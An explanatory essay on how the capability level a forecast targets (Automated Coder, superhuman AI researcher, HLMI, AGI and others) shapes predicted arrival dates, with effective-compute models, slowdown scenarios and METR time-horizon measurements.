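# How the Targeted Capability Level Changes Forecasts of When AI Systems Will Be Built

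## What a forecast of AI arrival is aimed at

A forecast of AI arrival is an estimate of when AI systems will first reach a stated capability level, called the forecast's target, such as writing all of an AI company's software or doing every job better than people can. Researchers, professional forecasters and policy analysts have published many such estimates, with dates ranging from the next few years into the next century. The dates vary partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving and partly because they choose different targets.

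Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. The researchers' pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the pooled forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The two targets sound almost alike, and Grace and colleagues call the gap between the forecasts surprising and write that they do not know what accounts for it.

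Both years are medians, and a median is one point on something larger. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates, and people in the field call this distribution a timeline. The median is the date with half of the probability before it. Percentiles work the same way: the tenth percentile has a tenth of the probability before it, and for the task question it fell in 2027, twenty years ahead of the median. (Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and then averaged the curves, so 2047 is the median of the average curve, which need not be the date that a typical respondent would give.)

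Many forecasters do not estimate the date directly. They first ask how large a training run the target would take. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods that lets developers get the same performance from fewer operations. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency from better algorithms

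If a company uses ten times as many operations as before, and its newer methods need only a third as many operations for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold, or about one and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A forecaster can use this measure to place several targets on one scale, with harder targets higher up, and then estimate when developers will reach each one. This requires a fairly exact definition of each target.

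### The main targets

Four of the targets that recur in this literature come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They are the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher, Top-Expert-Dominating AI and artificial superintelligence. Grace and colleagues' two survey targets are high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor. Transformative AI is an older target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organization RAND, traces it to Holden Karnofsky in 2016.

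| Target | Definition | What would show that it had been met |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company | With no human coders, and with 5% of its computing power running the AI, the company moves as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AI that can fully automate AI research, making human researchers unnecessary to it | On 1% of the company's computing power, the AI chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers as skilled as the company's best; it also passes the AC test |
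| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, and could do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI computing power |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No task remains at which human workers are better or cheaper, leaving aside those where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service |
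| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | For every occupation, truck driver and surgeon included, developers could build a machine that beats human workers on quality and cost; nobody need have put one to work |
| Transformative AI | AI that causes a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution | Economic statistics, for instance a tenfold acceleration of growth |
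| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | An AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The TED-AI trial again, but with the AI above the best human by twice the distance that separates the best human from the median professional |

The table orders the targets only roughly from narrow to broad. ASI and TED-AI both cover cognitive work, but ASI comes last because of how well it has to perform. Read literally, HLMI and FAOL also include physical work. Most of these trials are impossible to run. The AI Futures Project describes its trials as thought experiments in which someone places the future system in a present-day company. Grace and colleagues set no trial, so for their two targets the table states what the wording implies.

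Two forecast dates for "HLMI" or "ASI" may refer to different events, because sources define these terms differently. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) covers every task. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, the "H" can stand for "human" and the definition is less demanding, requiring only that machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, uses "ASI" only for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, while the AI Futures Project compares its ASI with the best individuals.

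### What makes one target harder than another

A target can require longer work. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reserves "AGI" for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as experts, even on complicated projects lasting months. A model that answers questions expertly for ten minutes may be far from meeting that definition. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

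A forecast's target includes a success rate as well as a task length. A system that gets a two-hour job right half of the time is useful to someone who can easily check its output, but it cannot replace that person. A forecaster who requires success in 80% of attempts will therefore find a shorter time horizon for the same model than one who requires 50%, and will usually predict a later arrival date for systems that can do tasks of a given length.

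The definitions above also differ in the share of work they require, from 90% of tasks to 95% of remote jobs to every task. The step from 95% to every task may be larger than it looks, because the target is then met only when AI can do the hardest task, and nobody knows today which task that is or when AI will be able to do it.

How well an AI system must perform depends on whether it is compared with a typical worker, the median person paid for the job, the top expert or a whole team of experts. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that people differ too much at any kind of cognitive work for there to be a single "human level", and that AI may be far better than people in some abilities and well below them in others. Partly for this reason, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades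 performance separately from generality, and both separately from autonomy.

The targets also limit how much a system can cost to run. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than workers as well as better. The AC may use 5% of a company's computing power and the SAR only 1%, because companies now spend more human labor on coding than on choosing experiments. A system could match the best researchers and still miss the SAR target because it needs more than 1% of the company's computing power.

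Targets also differ in whether they are defined by a system's capabilities or by its effects on the world. An AC exists once one company has it, even if no outsider knows. Transformative AI cannot exist in secret in the same way because it is defined by its effect on the economy or society. That effect depends on law, investment and habit as well as on the system itself.

Even within one kind of target, the exact threshold matters, and it matters most to people who expect the target soon. Ajeya Cotra discusses the example of full automation of AI research in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She had earlier defined it as the point at which the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, a figure she calls arbitrary. She now distinguishes three thresholds. At *adequacy*, machines can make some progress in a sector with no people at all. Tractors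 and harvesters fall short of this because they would stand idle without farmers, however much they add to the harvest. At *parity*, removing the AI systems would slow the sector down more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, output rises when the people leave, as in chess, where a computer plays better without a human partner.

For AI research, Cotra guesses, without a model, that adequacy will come within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The wait is then roughly two, four or five years depending on the threshold, which is what she means when she writes that a change of definition can double or triple a short median forecast. Even if her guesses are wrong, three extra years would more than double a two-year wait but barely change a forecast for 2116.

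### Targets with a fixed order, and targets without one

An SAR must by definition also qualify as an AC, so no SAR can exist before the first AC does. The two are nested levels, and a consistent forecaster has to respect the order in every year *t*:

P(SAR by year *t*) ≤ P(AC by year *t*)

Every percentile of the SAR timeline therefore falls on or after the same percentile of the AC timeline. The definitions don't determine the size of the gap, which could be ten years, or zero if one system passes both tests on the day it is finished.

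TED-AI and transformative AI could arrive in either order. TED-AI would come first if regulation or cost kept it inside one company and out of the wider economy for years. Transformative AI would come first if cheap systems that still trail top experts in many fields sped up growth enormously through sheer numbers.

Other pairs have a likely but not guaranteed order. Ryan Greenblatt, who introduced the TED-AI level in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, places the SAR "probably below" it because a TED-AI must match people at all cognitive tasks, including vision, and automating AI research might not require that. He adds that a TED-AI implies full automation of AI research only if one ignores cost. The SAR definition sets a tight budget, so a very expensive TED-AI could in principle arrive before any SAR.

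The two survey targets look nested as well. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL cannot come later than HLMI. In the pooled survey answers, it comes 69 years later. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable, but on the plainest reading of the two definitions, the pooled answers are in the wrong order.

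### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is the broadest recent attempt to separate forecasts that conflict from those that merely have different targets. It distinguishes three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products and workflows include that ability. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability existence, while economists mostly forecast societal transformation, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

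The time between the stages is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that capable AI systems might help deploy themselves. The number of chatbot users is a weak measure of the kind of deployment that matters here, but software clearly can spread faster than electric motors did.

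Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement but not all of it. People with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions, for example about whether larger versions of current methods will be enough. The 2023 survey supports this, since its respondents all read the same definition of HLMI and still gave a wide range of dates. Their answers also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

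Some caution about the review is in order. Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. They report that the drafts sometimes conflated distinct concepts, and although they checked every reference, some conflation seems to have survived. The survey medians in the review match the original. What the review tells readers about the meaning of those medians is less reliable:

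- It states that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment." The survey question instructed respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues do suggest that some respondents may have read it as a question about adoption anyway, but that would be a misreading of the target.
- When it reports the 69-year gap, it describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." That wording belongs to an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) set out to update. It is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply.
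- It puts framing effects within a single definition at ten to 15 years. The difference between 17 and 34 years is larger than that.

The first two errors matter most because they make the long gap between HLMI and FAOL seem easier to explain than it is. The gap would be natural if FAOL required deployment, or if HLMI required only typical performance in most professions. Neither the actual wording nor the three stages explain it.

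### Whether "AGI" is a usable target

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most familiar name for what people forecast, but it is not in the table because no single definition has become standard. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." METR requires expert-level work in the vast majority of non-physical fields. *From AGI to ASI* uses it to mean roughly the level of the median human. METR also lists purely economic definitions, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

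The argument for dropping the term "AGI" is that nobody can say when AGI has been reached. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI, and more test results would not have settled that. A similar dispute arose more recently when the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Others, including Cotra, objected in Planned Obsolescence and elsewhere. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes using a more specific event instead, the arrival of a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra considers this plausible within five to ten years. The AI Futures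 Project has also replaced "AGI" as a target with levels such as the AC and TED-AI.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a more radical objection, that the idea of AGI is itself wrong. It argues that human abilities are too limited to be the measure of anything "general," and that a human-centered goal gives developers an unnecessarily narrow idea of what to aim for. That may be a good reason to build something else, but it is a weaker objection to AGI as a forecasting target, because a forecaster can reasonably ask when machines will match people whether or not people's abilities are general.

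Defenders of the term "AGI" mostly treat its vagueness as a measurement problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, sets out a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses ten cognitive domains drawn from psychometrics, with a well-educated adult as the standard. According to the RAND review, GPT-4 scores 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scores 57%. Forecasters can use such scores to compare models, but they cannot tell from the score alone which jobs a system at 100% could do.

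A better reason for keeping a broad term is that specific events have their own drawbacks as targets. Sarma and colleagues observe that prediction platforms need verifiable criteria, which narrow the target and make it easier to reach, so the platforms' dates are probably too early for anyone who has the broader idea in mind. Developers may also reach a single named milestone by some special route while the rest of what people meant by AGI remains far off. The AI Futures Project still uses "AGI" to refer loosely to its whole bundle of milestones. This seems about right, since the word can serve as a heading while each probability and date applies to a defined event under it.

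Using a grander term than "AI" would not make a forecast's target clearer. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, which relays a CNBC report. About a month later, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk were using the new term on their companies' earnings calls for the same technology that the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet still called AI.

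## How a capability level is turned into a date

A forecaster who has defined a target can date it by treating it as a distance. Let R(L) be the effective compute that capability level L requires, and E the effective compute behind the best system today. Effective compute grows by multiplication, so the sensible scale is logarithmic, and the distance left to cover is log R(L) − log E. If the logarithm of effective compute grows by *g* a year, then

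wait for level L = (log R(L) − log E) / *g*

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a capability level that needs a thousand times today's effective compute is about three years away.

When a forecaster compares two levels, today's position drops out:

time from level 1 to level 2 = (log R(L₂) − log R(L₁)) / *g*

How much later a higher level arrives therefore depends only on how much more effective compute it requires and on whether growth has changed by the time developers get there. A level that sounds like a huge advance might need only three times the effective compute of the level below it, and at tenfold growth a year it would follow about six months later. An error in E shifts both dates by the same amount, whereas an error in *g* also changes the gap between them.

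R(L) is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, because nobody has yet built the system in question. Some forecasters base it on estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, and others extrapolate from what today's systems can automate. Sarma and colleagues report that newer data on compute and algorithms moved the central estimates of such models from around 2040 to around 2030, by changing the growth side of the formula and not the target.

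### A model with eight parameters

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, applies this calculation to the automation of AI research. Kwa wanted something easier to understand than the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters and in which a single one of them (whether the growth of time horizons speeds up) could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His model has eight. Its central quantity is *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and *f* is a logistic function of log effective compute, meaning an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 toward 1. The curve is easiest to read as odds:

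*f* / (1 − *f*) = (E / E₅₀)^*v*

E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* measures how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa assumes that 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2. At 1/*v* = 2.5, developers need about 12 times as much effective compute to go from automating 50% of the tasks to automating 73%.

His starting values have software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, which makes effective compute grow 13-fold. If that rate held, the steps would look like this:

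| Step in the automated share | Increase in effective compute needed | Time at 13-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | about 240-fold | 2.1 years |
| 90% to 99% | about 400-fold | 2.3 years |
| 99% to 99.9% | about 320-fold | 2.3 years |

Engineers call each of these improvements in reliability or coverage another "nine". Each nine cuts the share left to people by a factor of ten, and past 90% on a logistic curve, each takes about the same multiple of effective compute. Kwa's intuition is that once AI does more than half of the research, each unit of progress will let developers automate a constant fraction of what remains. He also chose the logistic because it is the simplest curve between 0 and 1, so the equal spacing of the nines is an assumption of his model and was not derived from data.

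*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the same shape with a different method. The paper ranks research tasks by how long they take a human expert, assumes that a model can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, and fits a power law to the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do, whatever the current horizon.

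With Tadepalli's doubling time of 131 days, however, a nine would take about eleven months instead of 2.3 years. The exponent of the power law is uncertain, and at the low end of Tadepalli's range a nine also takes 2.3 years. The power law also describes benchmark tasks, and real research may contain many more projects that last for months. The two models agree that each nine should take roughly as long as the one before, but together they leave that length of time uncertain by a factor of two or more.

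### The full model and its results

Thirteenfold growth is only the starting rate in Kwa's METR model. Software efficiency S then grows at a rate proportional to

(H / (1 − *f*))^α × C^ζ / S^β

where H is human research labor and C is compute. The term 1 − *f* is there because people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. At 90% automation they can concentrate on a tenth of the work, and at 99% on a hundredth. This feedback makes the full model faster than the same model would be if automation did nothing for research.

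Kwa's ranges put α around 0.2, so concentrating labor a hundredfold speeds up software progress only about 2.5 times. Meanwhile, β makes each improvement harder to find than the last, and growth in staff and compute slows after 2029. In Kwa's simulations, software efficiency grows very fast but slower than exponentially.

The full model therefore gives later dates than the constant-growth arithmetic in the table. Kwa assumes AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. From there, steady 13-fold growth with 1/*v* = 2.5 would reach 99% between mid-2030 and mid-2031. The full model's median for 99% is 2032 (late 2032 in the note's summary, mid-2032 further down). In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035, even though AI never does quite all of the work.

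Kwa varied each parameter in turn to see how far the median moved. Slow automation (a high 1/*v*) and steeply diminishing returns (a high β) delayed it most. But the median moves into 2036 only if 1/*v* exceeds 3.6, which means that going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 37-fold gain in efficiency. A β of 0.9 moves it only to 2034. The split between labor and compute hardly matters, because both are growing quickly. Kwa concludes from this and similar experiments that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

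That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. Kwa calls the inputs "basically educated guesses" and writes that he does not put much weight on the exact dates. He spent about 15 hours on the project, and there was too little automation before 2025 to test the model against the past. Although a sensitivity analysis can identify which guesses matter, it cannot show that their ranges are wide enough.

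For example, the model starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. At 3.5-fold, a nine would take 2.6 years, which changes the forecast little, but a rate at either end of the interval would change it a great deal.

The starting point is uncertain too. Kwa (2026) estimated in July that coding agents had made researchers at Anthropic about 2.5 times as productive, based on the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code as before. If AI had sped up research that much by automating tasks, it would be doing at least 60% of them, near the top of what the February model implies for mid-2026. The comparison is loose because the July figure measures how much faster each researcher works, while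 the model expresses the speedup as an equivalent number of extra researchers, who partly duplicate one another's work. AI-written code may also be wordier or less useful than the code it replaced, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### What a slowdown does to higher levels

So far *g* has been roughly constant, but Kwa assumes that it will change. In his model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, after which the rate falls steadily to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Research staff double every year until 2029 and grow by 10% a year afterward.

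A simplified case shows what this does to the dates. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for four years and by a third of that from then on:

| Distance to the level (orders of magnitude) | Wait with steady growth | Wait with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years | 3 years | none |
| 5 | 5 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| 7 | 7 years | 13 years | 6 years |
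| 9 | 9 years | 19 years | 10 years |

The date for the lowest level doesn't change because developers reach it before the slowdown. Levels beyond the point where growth slows are no harder than before, but each is delayed in proportion to its distance from that point. Two such levels that are two orders of magnitude apart would be reached two years apart under steady growth and six years apart after the slowdown.

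A slowdown also delays the late end of a forecast more than the early end. Suppose a forecaster thinks a level is about five orders of magnitude away, give or take two. Under steady growth, that means five years, give or take two. With the slowdown, the central estimate is seven years, the early end is still three, and the late end is 13. This is one reason forecasts for demanding targets have long late tails. A forecaster can think a target is quite likely to arrive within a few years and also give a substantial probability to a wait of decades, without holding any unusual view about the target itself.

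Whitfill and colleagues have published the most direct forecast of this kind. Their model links the time horizon to effective compute, and algorithmic progress to the compute that developers spend on experiments. If new algorithms come from experiments, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, and the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

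OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030 imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. When the forecast includes this slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. This delay is longer because AI would reach 80% later even without the slowdown, so more of the progress towards it would happen while compute is growing slowly.

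These dates are illustrative, as Whitfill and colleagues themselves say of the scenario, and three of their assumptions deserve attention:

- Experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers alone. Adding human labor makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.
- Each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time horizon by the same factor. Their data hint at diminishing returns, and when they allow for them the delay for week-long tasks (at a 50% success rate) grows from two years to seven.
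- Time horizons grow at their 2019–2025 average until compute slows. They have grown faster than that since 2023, and if this continues, more levels will fall on the near side of the slowdown.

Forecasts disagree about how soon compute growth will slow. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that current trends can continue until 2030, though a change in investor sentiment could end them sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then, and that developers would need until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining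 compute. On that view, capability levels that AI does not reach in the next few years may be decades away.

The exception for commercial success matters a lot because revenue pays for compute. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* sets a level of Nvidia revenue at which AI could automate remote work, then estimates how long revenue will take to reach it. The wait is seven to eight years if revenue keeps growing by a constant percentage, but centuries if it grows in a straight line, as the essay says it had since early 2023 (about $20 billion more in annualized revenue each quarter). The author considers the second estimate clearly too pessimistic, and revenue has since grown faster than the straight line. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* reported a rise over the year to August 2026 that works out to about two and a half times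 that pace. This counts against forecasts in which the slowdown has already begun, though it doesn't show that growth will continue into the 2030s.

### Whether one number can stand for capability

All of these calculations assume that effective compute alone determines what a system can do. If so, better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable, and adding compute should improve models at the same rate regardless of the methods used to build them.

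Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms and differ only in scale. They plotted time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, and found roughly straight lines with similar slopes. A single shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families, and for 95% after they corrected for how each model balanced size against training data. They estimate that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They do not consider this decisive, because it rests on two families, the lines flatten somewhat at the top, and they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks.

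The history of algorithms gives less support to the assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways a new method can help, using a line that relates capability to the log of training compute. The method can shift the whole line upward, which saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so a single multiplier describes the saving fully. It can also make the line steeper, in which case the saving depends on the size of the training run.

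*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the largest improvements between 2017 and 2023 were of the steeper kind, whose efficiency gains increase as training runs grow. Two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The figure involves extrapolation, so the exact share is uncertain. If it is roughly right, the estimate that algorithms improved threefold a year partly reflects how quickly training runs were growing.

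This means a slowdown in compute growth would slow progress more than the simple formula implies, because developers would lose both the extra compute and some of the algorithmic gains that appear only at larger scale. In the extreme case, where new methods help only on larger runs, capability would stop improving once compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute.

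A single scale may also fail to cover different kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI systems, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, and point out that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. In that case, an Automated Coder and high-level machine intelligence would be on different scales, and a forecaster could not get from one date to the other by adding orders of magnitude.

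If a target also limits running costs, as the Superhuman AI Researcher does, its date is the first date when AI both has the skill and is cheap enough to run. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research it delivers per unit of compute on those tasks, because no number of first-year computer science students can match one outstanding researcher, and many copies of a weak model may not either. Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten between sources, according to Tadepalli. A forecaster who is fairly sure when AI will have the skill may therefore still be unsure when it will be cheap enough.

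### Levels with no finite requirement

The formula gives a date only if R(L) is finite. Kwa's METR model uses a logistic curve that approaches 100% automation but never reaches it, so a target that requires automating every task has an infinite R(L) and no date. Kwa chose this as a conservative assumption and did not claim that any particular task is beyond AI.

In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at a finite point. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. If Kwa's curve had that ceiling and were otherwise unchanged, it would reach full automation at the point where it now reaches about 95%. Raising the ceiling from 100% to 105% therefore changes the forecast for full automation from "never" to a date earlier than Kwa's date for 99%. No data can yet settle which ceiling is right, because nobody has observed the top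 of the curve. A forecaster can avoid the problem by forecasting when AI will automate 99% of tasks instead of all of them. The forecast's sensitivity to the ceiling is a good reason to be wary of precise dates for high-level machine intelligence.

A more fundamental objection is that, for some abilities, no amount of extra compute may make up for the lack of a better training method. If a job requires retaining what one learns from experience, and a method produces systems that cannot do this, a larger training run may just produce a more knowledgeable system with the same defect. The date would then depend on when someone finds a different method, which growth in compute predicts only indirectly, because more compute allows more experiments.

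Forecasters can allow for this by giving a probability *p* that the requirement is finite under the methods they are extrapolating:

P(L by year *t*) = *p* × P(L by year *t*, if the requirement is finite) + (1 − *p*) × P(L by year *t*, if it needs a new method)

If *p* is 0.7 and the forecaster ignores new methods for now, the timeline levels off at 70%, and its median falls at the 71st percentile of the first forecast. If *p* is 0.4, the timeline has no median until the forecaster accounts for new methods. For nested levels, *p* can only stay the same or fall as the target rises, because a method that reaches the higher level has also reached the lower one.

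## Longer tasks and higher reliability

Forecasters can also take the length of task that models complete today and how fast it is growing, and estimate when it will reach the length that the target requires. They usually measure this length with METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project used the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, so its dates depended on the task length and success rate that its forecasters thought would be enough.

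### How METR measures a time horizon

AI benchmarks tend to become useless within a few years because models reach the top score and the next, harder test uses a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR got around this by using one scale, the time a task takes a person, for three sets of tasks ranging from one-second steps to eight-hour research problems.

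The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score every answer. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Gary Marcus, describes one of the longer tasks in the original suite, which is to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones without processing any of them twice. The task has a 3,000-word specification and took human experts nearly 24 hours on average.

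METR times professionals with about five years of relevant experience, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Typically about four of them attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successes or no valid timing and used an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

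Each model then gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, α reflects the model's overall ability, and β sets how steeply *p* falls each time *t* doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the value at which *p* is 80%.

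A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model could not reach a 1,000-hour horizon by solving 1,000 one-hour problems, because METR wants tasks that can't be trivially split up. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a contractor. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

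### The readings so far

The earlier figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figures for the Opus models and GPT-5.2 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied them from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | | |
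| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at least 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | | |

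The intervals widened because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed that people should take the warnings about noise in these measurements literally. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

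METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out on November 20 with new evaluations of public models. The evaluations added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. The figure for Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it and a doubling time of 3.6 months from The Information. The figure is rounded and has passed through two outlets, so it should not carry much weight, but it fits the earlier trend. It also exceeds what the slower 2019–2025 trend implied for the end of 2026, which a METR staff member calculates in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* as somewhat less than 20 hours.

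### What the readings leave out

METR's analysis treats the human times as exact, but they are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to recruit more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

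Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was within the two-to-30-minute range. Current models are well past that range, so the finding is no reason to expect the next few doublings to be unusually easy or hard.

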